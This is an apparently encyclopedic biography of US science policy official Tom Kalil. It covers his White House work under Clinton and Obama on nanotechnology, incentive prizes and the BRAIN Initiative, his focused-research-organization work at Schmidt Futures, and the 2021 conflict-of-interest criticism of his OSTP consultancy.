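# Tom Kalil: a career in science policy from Clinton's National Economic Council to Renaissance Philanthropy

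## How did Tom Kalil reach the White House, and what did he do there under Clinton?

Tom Kalil is an American science and technology policy official who spent sixteen years on the White House staff. He worked for President Bill Clinton's National Economic Council from 1993 to 2001, then for the University of California, Berkeley, until Barack Obama's election. He served in Obama's White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from 2009 to 2017, and worked for Schmidt Futures, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropy, from 2017 to 2024. In May 2024 he launched Renaissance Philanthropy, which directs donors' money to science and technology, and he is its chief executive.

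Kalil was trained in political science and economics. Under Clinton, he had no research budget and almost nobody reporting to him, so his ability to change what research the government funded depended on the offices around him.

### The offices and the budget

Clinton set up the National Economic Council (NEC) in 1993 to coordinate economic policy for the president, much as the National Security Council coordinates foreign policy and defence. It had twenty to thirty staff. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science but has little formal authority, according to Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*, an interview with Kalil. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the budget proposal that the president sends to Congress, so it has more control over research money than the other two.

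Congress appropriates that money to agencies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF), which makes grants to universities. Before an agency sends its request to Congress, OMB gives it "guidance" on how much to ask for, the agency submits a draft in early September, and the White House settles the figures near the end of the year. An aide with no budget of his own can get a subject onto the list of priorities that goes out in spring, persuade agencies to request money for it, and argue for it in December.

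Kalil described another way to get initiatives funded under Clinton to Karoub (2005) in *Taking some initiative in D.C*, an interview for the nanotechnology trade publication *Small Times*. OMB's director held back some money for new initiatives or increases to old ones, and the White House policy offices pitched the president on how to spend it. Kalil later called this way of working "influence without authority".

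### From trade policy to the NEC

Kalil earned a bachelor's degree in political science and international economics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and did graduate work at the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy, near Boston. In the summer of 1987 he volunteered for the presidential campaign of Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts. He said he chose Dukakis mainly because the campaign was nearby, in *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), a podcast interview that is the fullest account of his early career. He got in because few people were competing for places so early in the race and he knew something about international trade, on which the candidates disagreed. He joined the "issues department", which wrote position papers and prepared the candidate for debates.

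Before entering government, Kalil also worked as a trade specialist in the Washington office of the law firm Dewey Ballantine, where he handled technology policy and trade with Japan for the Semiconductor Industry Association. He was the principal staffer to Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder who then chaired the association's technology committee.

Dukakis lost in 1988, but several of the people Kalil had worked for moved on to Clinton. In the autumn of 1992 they asked him to come to Little Rock to write position papers. After the election Clinton chose Robert Rubin, an investment banker who had never worked in government, to head the new NEC. Rubin asked the campaign staff whom he should hire, and they named Kalil. By Kalil's account, Rubin was highly sceptical, but Kalil didn't know this, so he was relaxed in the interview, and he got the job at 29. Kalil is the only source for this story,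 and he attributes a good part of it to luck.

### The technology portfolio

At the NEC Kalil handled technology, which in 1993 mainly meant what Vice President Al Gore called the information superhighway. Kalil was in touch with computer-networking researchers and with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for speculative research. On DARPA's 45-megabit connection he saw Mosaic, an early graphical web browser, run as it would for ordinary users years later, and he demonstrated it around the White House. He told Wiblin and Harris that most people there first heard of the internet from him, which is hard to check, though Gore at least already knew about it. Kalil says the episode gave him credibility when he later argued for nanotechnology, because colleagues remembered that he had been right before.

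Companies also brought work to Kalil, and he gives the export controls on supercomputers as an example. Congress had passed a law fixing the level of performance at which a computer counted as a supercomputer, and only a formal determination by the president could change it. The limit stayed the same as computers got faster. If performance doubles every two years, ordinary desktops will reach a limit set at 32 times their current performance in ten years, and one set at four times in four years. Apple told the White House that one of its computers was about to legally become a supercomputer. Kalil's office agreed that this made no sense, because the rule would reduce American exports without improving security.

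Kalil also worked on NetDay, a volunteer drive to wire schools for the internet. According to Wiblin and Harris's summary, Clinton believed someone had already organised it and decided to announce it in person, so the staff had to put it together at the last minute.

The Next Generation Internet was more deliberate. The government had funded the internet since 1969, and in the 1990s it adopted an explicit policy of leaving commercial service to private companies. It would spend federal research money on whatever came next, in this case a network a thousand times faster than anything on sale. From this programme and a later one, Information Technology for the 21st Century, Kalil learned what he called the "initiative model", in which a field of research gets a name and a presidential announcement, and senior people start to pay attention to it. He also worked on a change in the law that let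 DARPA offer prizes.

Kalil has named flat-panel displays as a failure. The government put some money into them after Korea and Japan had come to dominate the market, and he doubts that much came of it. He concluded that the government should back fields in which no country had yet taken the lead.

### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where materials show properties that they lack in bulk. It fitted Kalil's lesson well in the late 1990s because no country was clearly ahead. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates federal nanotechnology research, is the best documented project he worked on under Clinton and the best case for separating his contribution from other people's.

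The idea for the National Nanotechnology Initiative came from the agencies. Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer at NSF, had won a small programme on nanoparticles there in 1990. By his own account in *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2007), he brought together a few researchers and officials in November 1996 to work out a vision for the whole field. *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (National Research Council, 2002) dates the first regular meetings among agency staff to the same month. Kalil contacted Roco in 1997 after seeing his publications. Roco then pressed for a formal interagency group that would cut across disciplines. He considered getting one a victory, because an earlier plan would have placed the subject under materials research. The group began work in the autumn of 1998 with Roco as chair and Kalil as White House co-chair.

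The White House then held a competition to choose research topics to favour in the budget for fiscal year 2001, which would begin in October 2000. Roco (2023), in *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years*, credits Kalil with co-organising it. On 11 March 1999 (Roco later gave the date as the 10th), Roco had ten minutes at OSTP to propose a half-billion-dollar nanotechnology initiative. OSTP was also considering more than two dozen rival topics. The discussion lasted about two hours. The historian W. Patrick McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, writes that nanotechnology had beaten its rivals by the end of the meeting. Roco writes only that those present agreed to consider it as a national priority, and that few experts gave it even a small chance. The months of further approvals that followed suggest that Roco's account is right.

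Kalil was more closely involved in the nanotechnology plan than McCray's account suggests, in which Roco presents it to Kalil and Neal Lane, Clinton's science adviser, as though to two judges. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) lists Kalil among both the leaders of the working group that made the proposal and the members of the committee above it. Karoub credits him with helping to get Roco before that committee.

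On 20 May 1999, OSTP announced its guidance to agency heads for the coming budget. The guidance named nanotechnology as one of eleven research areas that needed coordinated investment, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *White House and Congress Show Support for Nanotechnology* (1999). The listing did not come with funding, so agencies still had to request it.

Kalil's own contribution is clearest here. He told Karoub that he went directly to the heads of the science agencies and promised to fight for any increase they proposed for nanotechnology, and to push for larger budgets overall. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a 2005 article by Lane and Kalil, adds that the offer covered requests above OMB's guidance. Agency heads have good reason to avoid such requests, which are likely to fail. If OMB grants the new item but holds the total, the money comes out of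 an older programme. Kalil's offer reduced both risks. He said it was "a credible promise" because the NEC had a large part in preparing the president's budget at the end of the year. The evidence for the promise comes from Kalil and Lane, who made it, rather than from the agency heads.

He also put scientists' technical descriptions into plain language. They told him about contrast agents for MRI scans, materials with a stiffness of so many gigapascals, and memory that could hold 10^15 bits (about 125 terabytes) in a cubic centimetre. He turned these into images of cancers found before the eye could see them, materials stronger than steel at a fraction of the weight, and the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube. All three images appear in the speech Clinton gave at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) on 21 January 2000, as the National Science and Technology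 Council quoted it a few weeks later. This is decent evidence that Clinton used phrasing that Kalil wrote or had a hand in.

By then, OMB had recommended nanotechnology in November as the year's only new research initiative, and the president's outside science advisers had endorsed it in December. Kalil says that speechwriters tried to cut it from the State of the Union address and that Clinton kept it in. He also acknowledges that the circumstances were favorable. The government was running surpluses, and the president and vice president liked science. Information technology made up 8 percent of the economy but accounted for a third of its growth, which made it easy to believe that research would bring future prosperity.

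Clinton asked Congress for $495 million, up from $270 million. The table compares his request, as published by the National Science and Technology Council, with what the agencies received, as reported by the National Research Council.

| Agency | FY 2000 ($m) | Clinton's request, FY 2001 ($m) | Received, FY 2001 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 97 | 217 | 150 |
| Department of Defense | 70 | 110 | 123 |
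| Department of Energy | 58 | 94 | 88 |
| National Institutes of Health | 32 | 36 | 40 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 8 | 18 | 33 |
| NASA | 5 | 20 | 22 |
| Others | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 270 | 495 | 464 |

Congress approved close to the total Clinton had requested but divided it differently among the agencies. NSF, Roco's agency and the centre of the plan, got less than half of the increase Clinton had sought for it, while Defense got more than he had asked for. A White House aide could deliver the president's proposal, but Congress decided the funding. McCray describes senators who doubted that NSF could manage such a sudden increase, and a summer of lobbying in 2000 in which support from industry, especially semiconductor companies, helped persuade Congress.

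### Who did what

Roco has the strongest claim to credit for the initiative. He had worked on the subject for most of a decade, led the group that wrote the plan and made the case to the agencies. More than 150 experts helped set the research directions. McCray, the only academic historian to have studied this history at length, treats Roco as the central figure and mentions Kalil briefly as a well-placed advocate. Kalil noticed Roco early, helped bring the proposal into the White House, and used the NEC's place in the budget talks to support it. In 2019 he spoke of having "launched" several dozen research initiatives, including this one. The record supports the narrower description he and Lane gave of themselves in 2005, as "two of the primary White House advocates".

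Even his title varies with the source. In February 2000 the National Science and Technology Council listed him as a special assistant to the president at the NEC. The author note to the 2005 article by Lane and Kalil gives him two higher titles, deputy director of the NEC and deputy assistant to the president responsible for technology and economic policy. Unless the official list was out of date, he received those titles in his last year in office, and McCray uses one of them too early, for March 1999. Roco wrote in 2023 that Kalil had been leading the NEC, but he never did.

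Kalil left the White House when Clinton's term ended in January 2001. President George W. Bush's administration kept and enlarged the initiative, and in December 2003 Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which the House had passed by 405 votes to 19. The act authorised spending by five agencies up to fiscal year 2008, but left out the Department of Defense and the National Institutes of Health, two of the largest funders. Kalil, by then at Berkeley, welcomed the stability but told Karoub that an authorisation was "neither necessary nor sufficient" to bring in more money.

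### How large is the initiative?

Kalil told Wiblin and Harris in 2019 that the initiative had "resulted in a $23 billion investment". Recent biographies of him say $40 billion. Both figures are running totals, and they differ mostly because the larger one covers more years. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015), a Congressional Research Service report, counted $20.9 billion for fiscal years 2001 to 2015, with spending at about $1.5 billion a year by the end of that period. One or two more years at that rate give Kalil's figure. Roco put the total at about $40 billion by 2023, which matches the biographies. Eight more years at $1.5 billion would have brought the total to only about $33 billion, so the agencies must have reported larger sums in the later years, either because they spent more or because they counted more of their work as nanotechnology.

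The initiative has no fund of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service, the total is the sum of what each agency reports spending on nanoscale research from its own budget. Much of that spending did not need a White House initiative. The agencies were already spending $270 million in fiscal year 2000, more than double the 1997 amount by Roco's figures. Even if spending had stayed at that level, it would have accounted for about $4 billion of the $20.9 billion. Agency representatives also told the National Research Council that 25 to 30 percent of the $140 million increase in fiscal year 2002 came from reclassifying or reallocating research they already funded.

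## What did he do at Berkeley and in Obama's science office?

From 2001 to 2008 Kalil was special assistant for science and technology to Berkeley's chancellor. He developed research programmes across departments, mostly combining computing and nanotechnology with biology, and looked for outside partners for two state-backed research institutes, according to *Thomas Kalil* in LittleSis, a database of influential people.

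He also launched Big Ideas@Berkeley, a programme that supports student projects, according to *The Next Big Bet*, a 2016 profile in his old university's alumni magazine, *On Wisconsin*. Kalil told Wiblin and Harris that students often have ideas and lack only a little money, a deadline, permission and some advice on persuading people. So the programme put out a very broad call for ideas.

Kalil stayed involved in policy as a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank. In 2007 and 2008 he chaired the global health working group of the Clinton Global Initiative, the former president's forum for charitable pledges, and worked on maternal and child health, under-nutrition and vaccines. He came to admire how global health funders paid for vaccines, and later argued that other parts of government should copy their approach.

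### Holdren's deputy

After the 2008 election, the Obama campaign asked Kalil to run the transition team for OSTP, the White House science office. He had to prepare whoever became science adviser for the first hundred days and to carry out the promises Obama had made. Obama chose John Holdren, a physicist who had advised Clinton but never worked in government, and Holdren asked Kalil to stay on.

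Mervis (2009), in *Holdren's Top Deputy Is on the Job at OSTP*, independently reported that Holdren had created a post for Kalil, deputy director for policy. Holdren said he "didn't want to run OSTP without his help". The law gave Holdren four associate directors, but the Senate had to confirm each one, and by early April the president had nominated only one. Kalil could start immediately in the new post.

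Kalil was also senior adviser for science, technology and innovation at the NEC, his old office. His portfolio was so broad that people in his division joked, "If it's not technology, it's innovation." The White House's *President Obama's Top Ten Actions to Accelerate American Entrepreneurship* (2016), which he wrote with his colleague Doug Rand, covers tax breaks for start-ups, crowdfunding and visas for foreign science graduates.

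The White House's *Office of Science and Technology Policy Blog* (2011) called Kalil deputy director for policy around the end of July 2011, but by 19 June 2013 he was signing posts as deputy director for technology and innovation. The alumni magazine still used the old title in 2016.

### The team

Kalil had expected to spend his time teaching Holdren how to get things done in government. Then he asked if he could recruit people for projects that interested him, and found that he liked it. He had about 20 people at a time because there wasn't desk space for more, he said in *From Moonshots to Stagnation*, an interview in Harvard Kennedy School's *Student Policy Review*. Many of the appointments ended after a year or so unless he renewed them, which limited the harm from bad hires, and he admits he made some. He preferred people who arrived with a project they already cared about, much as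 he had with the Berkeley students.

Kalil often gives the example of Maya Shankar, who was finishing a postdoctoral fellowship in the neuroscience of decision-making when she emailed him with the subject line "Cass Sunstein says I should work for you". Sunstein, a legal scholar, had helped popularise the use of behavioural research in policy. Shankar wanted an American version of Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, which uses findings from psychology to improve public programmes. By Kalil's account, she arrived with no money, recruited 20 behavioural scientists, started 60 collaborations with agencies and got Obama to sign an executive order making the Social and Behavioral Sciences Team permanent.

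Obama issued the order in September 2015, but the White House team stopped work after he left office. A related group at the General Services Administration, which handles federal property and purchasing, kept running trials. This fits Kalil's own view that a new president can easily undo an executive order, so a policy is safer if career officials believe in it or Congress has put it into law.

Another recruit, Jennifer Erickson, worked on the waiting list for organ transplants, which had more than 120,000 people on it in April 2016. After leaving government, she campaigned with Greg Segal, founder of the nonprofit Organize, against one contractor's monopoly over the national transplant network. In 2023, Congress removed the provision protecting that monopoly. *Policy Entrepreneurship*, a guide from Renaissance Philanthropy, which Kalil now runs, gives Erickson and Segal part of the credit.

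### Incentive prizes

Unlike a research grant, which pays a team before it has done the work, an incentive prize pays whoever meets a stated goal, so the agency doesn't have to guess which team or method will succeed. Kalil likes to cite the Ansari X Prize, a private award of $10 million for a rocket that could carry the equivalent of three people to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. The goal was so specific that judges had almost nothing to decide.

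Kalil doesn't think prizes suit all research. Scientists often know their question without knowing what success would look like. A new company may also be unable to pay for years of work while it waits for a prize. In such cases he favours milestone payments, which NASA used with SpaceX for the Falcon 9 rocket. He says this cost NASA about $400 million, and that the usual approach would have cost $2 billion to $4 billion.

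Kalil's example for vaccines is the advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. Five countries and the Gates Foundation promised to buy a set number of doses at a set price if drug companies developed a safe and effective vaccine. Kalil contrasts such promises with about $2.6 trillion in federal loan guarantees, which he calls commitments "contingent on failure". The comparison is loose, since most borrowers repay and the guarantees cost far less than their face value.

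Kalil's involvement with prizes began under Clinton. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2000 let DARPA award up to $10 million a year in prizes, a power Kalil says he got for the agency. DARPA used it to hold races for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished in March 2004, but five did in October 2005, when a team from Stanford won $2 million. Kalil told Wiblin and Harris that the Google co-founder Larry Page was at the finish line and "promptly acquired the winning team", and that the self-driving car company Waymo came out of this. There is a connection, but Waymo took longer to develop than he makes it sound. Google hired the Stanford team's leader, Sebastian Thrun, along with engineers from rival teams, and began its car project in 2009.

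While at Berkeley, Kalil argued for prizes in a December 2006 discussion paper for the Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution. He said in a 2023 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Becoming a policy entrepreneur (with Tom Kalil)*, that once back in government he worked with the Senate to give every agency the power to offer prizes. The result was a section of the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010, which Obama signed in January 2011.

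Kalil describes the authority as covering prizes of up to $50 million, but the act allows an agency to offer more if it notifies Congress and waits 30 days. The head of the agency must also approve any competition that pays out more than $1 million in cash.

Kalil's accounts differ on how much of this was his doing. In *Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House*, an article about his methods, Kalil (2017) wrote that "we worked with Congress", in a passage that The Living Library reprints. Two years later he said "I was able to get all agencies the authority", but the earlier account is safer to rely on.

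Agencies didn't have to use their new power, so Kalil looked for someone to lead a network of officials who would use it. Getting Smart's *Driving Innovation from the White House* (2015) calls Kalil and Cristin Dorgelo, OSTP's chief of staff, "instrumental" in the growth of federal prizes. Its author, Tom Vander Ark, had worked with Dorgelo at the X Prize Foundation, so he was not a neutral observer.

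In a June 2016 post that Kalil co-wrote, the White House counted more than 700 competitions by over 80 agencies since 2010, with 250,000 people taking part. Kalil spoke of over 800 in 2019 and well over 1,000 in 2023. All these figures come from Challenge.gov, the government's website for such competitions. The official count starts before the 2011 law, so the earliest competitions must have relied on other powers, and Kalil overstates the law's use when he attributes the whole list to it.

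The totals also don't show whether the prizes were good value. Wiblin suggested to Kalil that officials might offer too much, or that companies might collect money for things they were going to do anyway. Kalil replied that prizes need a clear finish line and a lot of work in advance, which is sensible but doesn't answer either worry.

### The BRAIN Initiative

Scientists brought Kalil the idea for the BRAIN Initiative in late 2011 and 2012. Those who developed it included the neurobiologist Rafael Yuste, the geneticist George Church and the chemist Paul Alivisatos. They wanted to do for neuroscience what the Human Genome Project had done for genetics, and thought poor instruments were holding the field back. Researchers could record a very small number of neurons precisely, or take a blurred picture of the whole brain with a scanner, but could do little in between.

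Kalil says he first asked many other scientists whether the idea was premature and how much it would matter if it worked. He was comfortable with it partly because it didn't depend on any one theory of the brain, since better tools would help whichever theory turned out to be right. The National Nanotechnology Initiative had made a similarly broad bet on a class of materials.

He then had to explain the project to people who weren't neuroscientists. He and his team worked with Obama's speechwriters and came up with the phrase "Mapping the human brain", and he told HKS Student Policy Review that the project gained traction from there. Obama mentioned scientists mapping the brain in his State of the Union address in February 2013 and launched the initiative that April, though the journal says he announced it in the address.

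Obama first requested about $100 million, split between the National Institutes of Health (NIH), DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Getting Smart gives a starting figure of $300 million in combined public and private money. Kalil told Vander Ark in 2015 that the initiative could guide more than $4 billion over 12 years. An NIH panel led by the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and William Newsome had recommended a similar amount the year before, in the report that set the scientific agenda.

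By June 2016 the BRAIN Initiative had attracted $1.5 billion in public and private funds, according to the White House. That December, in the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress set aside roughly another $1.5 billion over ten years for NIH's share of the work. Kalil rightly points out that Congress almost never commits research money for so long. But the amount varied from year to year, and when the act's contribution dropped in fiscal year 2024, NIH's total for BRAIN fell from $680 million to $402 million.

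Kalil says, fairly, that he "was able to work with the neuroscience community" to launch the initiative. The scientists supplied the idea and the agencies ran the programmes. He vetted the proposal, helped put it into words a president could use and worked to get it into the budget.

### How he worked

Kalil calls this kind of work policy entrepreneurship, which means finding a policy that could be better and building the coalition to change it. His team collected rules for it on the whiteboard of his deputy, Kumar Garg, and the 2017 article sets out twelve of them. Outside government, the Helen Brown Group applied the rules to fundraising research, and a staff member at the University of Bristol applied them to digital education and called them "nothing earth-shattering perhaps but good solid advice".

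Linda Hill and Allison Wigen also wrote a Harvard Business School case about his team, published in August 2016 while he was still in office. Business schools write such cases for class discussion, not to measure whether a policy worked. Kalil's own examples are mostly successes he chose himself, so they can't show how often the same methods failed or what the agencies would have done without him. Hart (2014), in *An agent, not a mole*, argues that one test of OSTP is whether it tries to kill bad ideas, which Kalil discusses much less than getting ideas started.

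In a column for the Federation of American Scientists, Kalil warns against "pushing a proposed solution in the absence of reasonable evidence". He suggests small grants for new ideas and large ones only for those that have passed rigorous tests.

Visitors to Kalil's office often told him that their subject was important. When he asked what they wanted him to do, they said he should make it a priority, but many couldn't say what that would involve. So he asked them to imagine 15 minutes in the Oval Office with a president who would phone anyone on the planet. Whom should the president call, and what should he ask them to do? A visitor who could answer had the start of a coalition, and Kalil could then ask why each member would agree and what might stop them.

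Kalil's next step was usually to find out who "owns the paper", meaning who was drafting the document used to make or carry out the decision. People asked him how he got lines into the State of the Union address, and were disappointed to hear that he talked to the speechwriter. He told Statecraft that the hard part was building that relationship beforehand. For research money, the document was the president's budget, so he had to persuade OMB.

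He was wary of documents that led to no decisions. OSTP staff could spend a long time on workshops and clearances for a report about gaps in federal research, then just post it online. He made his team think at the start about what would happen after publication.

He also tried to make it easy for people to say yes. If he needed a cabinet secretary's support, he drafted an email and asked Holdren to send it. If an agency had nobody to work on a project and no money to hire anyone, his team offered to find a person for free, provided the agency supplied a desk and a phone.

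This took detailed knowledge of each agency. DARPA's projects end after about four years, so roughly a quarter of its budget, which Kalil put at $3.5 billion in 2019, becomes available each year. Its programme managers bring their own ideas, so the way to get DARPA to take up a subject is to find a first-rate scientist who wants to go there and run it. The National Science Foundation won't stop funding physics to make room for something else, so it generally needs extra money for a new subject. Kalil advised people who wanted more research on pandemics or AI safety to study the agencies in the same way.

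Kalil came to think that announcing a policy was about a third of the work. Some agencies acted meaningfully on a signed order, while others did the least they thought they could get away with, sometimes because they were overwhelmed. According to Kalil, Obama cared more about science and maths teaching than his own Department of Education did, so the staff had to keep reminding the department. To keep work moving, Kalil ended meetings by agreeing on the next step, told people to contact him if they got stuck, and checked in when he heard nothing.

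Obama wanted winners of science fairs and robotics competitions to visit the White House, as winning sports teams do. Kalil's office used these events as deadlines. In the weeks before each one, it asked companies, foundations and universities what they would be ready to announce there.

Wiblin doubted that this changed much, since companies might make polite promises and then do what they had planned anyway. Kalil conceded that no company would act against its shareholders' interests just because the White House asked. He thought the method worked where organisations gained by acting together, such as employers who had been poaching each other's technical workers and could train more of them instead. The White House credited Obama's campaign for science and maths education with more than $1 billion in private investment, but that figure doesn't show how much companies would have spent without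 the campaign.

The 2014 Ebola outbreak gave Kalil what policy specialists call a policy window, a short period when normally impossible proposals can be approved. Before the outbreak, he had talked to Dan Wattendorf, a DARPA programme manager who wanted a faster response to new diseases. Survivors of an infection carry antibodies that protect them. Wattendorf's programme aimed to identify those antibodies and make genetic material encoding them, which would be far faster than traditional vaccine development.

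When Ebola struck, Kalil called Wattendorf and asked if more money would help him move from preclinical work to clinical trials. The regular budget had no money for Ebola, so the administration was preparing an emergency request to Congress, which came to about $6 billion. Kalil got funding for the DARPA work added to the request. He thought the work might help against Ebola, but his main reason was that, if it succeeded, it would almost certainly help against later diseases.

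He told HKS Student Policy Review that he and his allies won the money over the active opposition of NIH, the Food and Drug Administration and BARDA, the health department's office for emergency drugs and vaccines. The interview doesn't give those agencies' reasons. It also credits Wattendorf's programme with a critical role in funding early mRNA vaccine research at Moderna, years before Covid-19. DARPA had awarded Moderna up to $25 million in October 2013, before the Ebola emergency, so its support for the company began without Kalil's addition to the budget request.

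## What did he do at Schmidt Futures, and why was his 2021 return to the White House criticised?

Kalil left the White House when Obama's term ended in January 2017 and became chief innovation officer of Schmidt Futures. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy supported science and technology through the organisation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Can Fund a Tech Revolution* (2024) describes his work there as leading public-private partnerships to support research.

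Kalil told Wiblin and Harris in 2019 that the job mattered because donors could pay for things that government and business both neglect. He said the federal government takes research seriously in defence, space, energy and health, but the agencies responsible for many other problems can hardly fund any.

His main example was poverty. In Spotlight on Poverty's *Leveraging Science and Technology to Confront Social Challenges*, an interview from the same year, he compared the Defense Department's research budget of $66 billion with the Labor Department's, which he said was essentially nothing. A version of the same text from ideas42, a behavioural science nonprofit, puts Labor's budget at $4 million. He later told Tyton Partners (2023), an education consultancy, that the figure was zero.

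Kalil said that the Defense Department had been able to start a programme that used AI to cut the time Navy recruits needed to learn a technical skill from years to months. The Labor Department, which is responsible for training low-paid workers, couldn't have conceived of one, let alone paid for it. He wondered what the agencies for labour, education and housing would attempt if they had a research arm like DARPA. One goal he suggested was to show that a course of six months or less could raise the income of a low-wage worker without a degree by at least $10,000.

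Schmidt Futures took up a small part of this agenda by paying for University of Chicago research on how to evaluate attempts to close the "word gap", the shortage of back-and-forth conversation between some young children in poor households and their parents. Kalil said research was no substitute for policies such as tax credits for low earners. He also wanted donors to campaign for the agencies to get their own research capacity.

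### Focused research organizations

Kalil saw another gap in medium-sized projects, which are too big for one university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. Universities reward publishable results more than large team efforts, and a company has little reason to build a tool or dataset and then give it away.

The government's usual answer is a centre grant, which might cover three universities and 20 lead researchers. In Hear This Idea's *Tom Kalil on Institutions for Innovation (with Matt Clancy)*, Kalil said each of the 20 "feels morally entitled to 5% of the budget" and more or less does their own thing. He argued that such a grant could never produce another Protein Data Bank, the public collection of protein structures that made DeepMind's AlphaFold possible. The example is awkward because thousands of separate laboratories filled that collection over several decades.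 His complaint about divided budgets makes more sense for a tool that one team must build from start to finish.

A focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit set up for a limited time to solve one defined scientific or technical problem. Like a start-up, it has a chief executive and full-time staff. The first ones were planned to have 10 to 30 employees, cost $20 million to $50 million and last three to seven years, according to Marblestone and Gamick in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*. Each one works through technical milestones and plans early for someone else, such as a foundation, government body or company, to look after its tools when it closes.

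Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick, who founded Convergent Research, the nonprofit that creates these organisations, have acknowledged mistakes. They first copied DARPA's practice of setting numerical goals years ahead, but research didn't keep to the schedule. Teams now reset their near-term goals several times a year and have fixed points at which they may abandon the project. Some of the organisations' founders also struggled to manage a growing staff, which graduate school rarely teaches scientists to do, and raising more money midway was hard.

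The idea came from researchers in Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT, most of whom were trying to map the brain, according to MIT Media Lab's *Former MIT researchers advance a new model for innovation*. They got to know Kalil while he was still at OSTP. Schmidt Futures (2021) credits Marblestone and Sam Rodriques with proposing the new kind of organisation in September 2020.

Kalil told Hear This Idea that his part began when Marblestone, then at DeepMind, offered to devote the next stage of his career to the idea. Kalil got him a fellowship, and the two spent a year interviewing more than 100 scientists and engineers. They asked each one to imagine this kind of funding existed and name an important bottleneck it could remove.

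Schmidt Futures announced Convergent Research on 12 October 2021, along with its first two organisations. E11 Bio develops tools for mapping the brain's wiring, and Cultivarium works to make little-used microbes available for biotechnology. Kalil co-wrote *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, a comment article in *Nature*, with Marblestone, Gamick and others. He now chairs Convergent. His biography at the Council on Competitiveness, a business and research group, says he "helped launch" it, which is fair because, as with the BRAIN Initiative, scientists brought the idea and Kalil helped them find money and a wider set of uses for it.

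Another of Convergent's organisations, the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, works on proteomics, the large-scale study of the proteins in a sample. Analysing many samples is slow and expensive. Marblestone and Gamick report that the institute has described methods for running nearly 30 times as many samples in parallel. They don't give its budget, only a range of $20 million to $50 million for the first organisations as a group. The result is a promising proof of concept, but by their own standard other laboratories also have to take up the tool.

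Convergent Research's *About us* reports almost $400 million raised since 2021 for almost a dozen organisations, or roughly $35 million each, ignoring Convergent's own costs. The money came from more than 30 donors, including the Schmidts, the Wellcome Trust and the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, so the model no longer depends on the couple who first paid for it. The British government has given initial support to an FRO of its own, Bind Research.

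Marblestone and Gamick think perhaps 100 to 200 problems suit this approach. By their own figures, that would cost between $2 billion and $10 billion, which helps explain why they are looking to governments for funding.

### Four months at OSTP

President Joe Biden's first OSTP director was the geneticist Eric Lander. He had led the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre whose board Schmidt chaired. On 28 March 2022 Politico published Alex Thompson's article "A Google billionaire's fingerprints are all over Biden's science office". Thompson reported that Kalil had worked at OSTP for four months in 2021 as an unpaid consultant while Schmidt continued to pay him, and that Kalil left after ethics complaints.

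Rachel Wallace, then OSTP's general counsel, told Politico that she and other lawyers there had noticed many staff with financial ties to Schmidt Futures. The Daily Beast quoted her as saying the lawyers were "increasingly concerned about the influence" Schmidt Futures could have through these staff. She was talking about the staff as a group.

The lawyers were worried because Schmidt had money in fields that OSTP dealt with, including AI. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), lists his investments in Rebellion Defense, which builds AI for the military, and in the AI companies Abacus.AI and Sandbox AQ. Schmidt had also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which urged Congress to spend far more on AI. A consultant on his payroll could therefore be giving the White House advice that affected his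 employer's investments.

Schmidt Futures replied the same day in its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022), denying any undue influence. It said that its staff had no authority to make policy decisions at OSTP and made none, and that Politico's article gave no example of such a decision. The statement doesn't mention Kalil by name.

This answers the charge that Schmidt's employees made policy, but a conflict of interest can exist before anyone makes a bad decision. Formal authority is also a poor test of Kalil's influence, because he had spent sixteen years in the White House getting agencies to act without any authority over them, and he taught others to do the same.

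The Daily Beast reported that the White House defended its relationship with Schmidt. Kalil doesn't appear to have replied in public, and no official body appears to have made a finding on whether he broke a rule.

### Schmidt's money and other government posts

Much of the criticism concerned a different arrangement, in which Schmidt Futures helped pay the salaries of people working in government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law from the early 1970s, lets universities, nonprofits and local governments lend staff to federal agencies for a limited time and keep paying them. Companies can't take part, and Schmidt Futures was a limited liability company. It gave money to the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that placed fellows in agencies through its Day One Project.

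Politico reported that at least two people at OSTP had been paid this way. One was Marc Aidinoff, a former Biden adviser, who spent six weeks there as a fellow. His fellowship ended when he became acting chief of staff.

Schmidt Futures said the practice was not new. OSTP had used pooled charitable money for more than 25 years, and the 1976 law that created the office instructs its director to draw on outside organisations. Schmidt Futures said it was one of 20 contributors to the fellowship fund and had no control over specific appointments.

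An August 2021 email makes the separation look less complete. An OSTP official wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff, according to a letter from Senator Grassley's office (2023) that cites Politico. At least one official therefore connected Schmidt's money with a named person before he started, though the email doesn't show that Schmidt Futures chose him.

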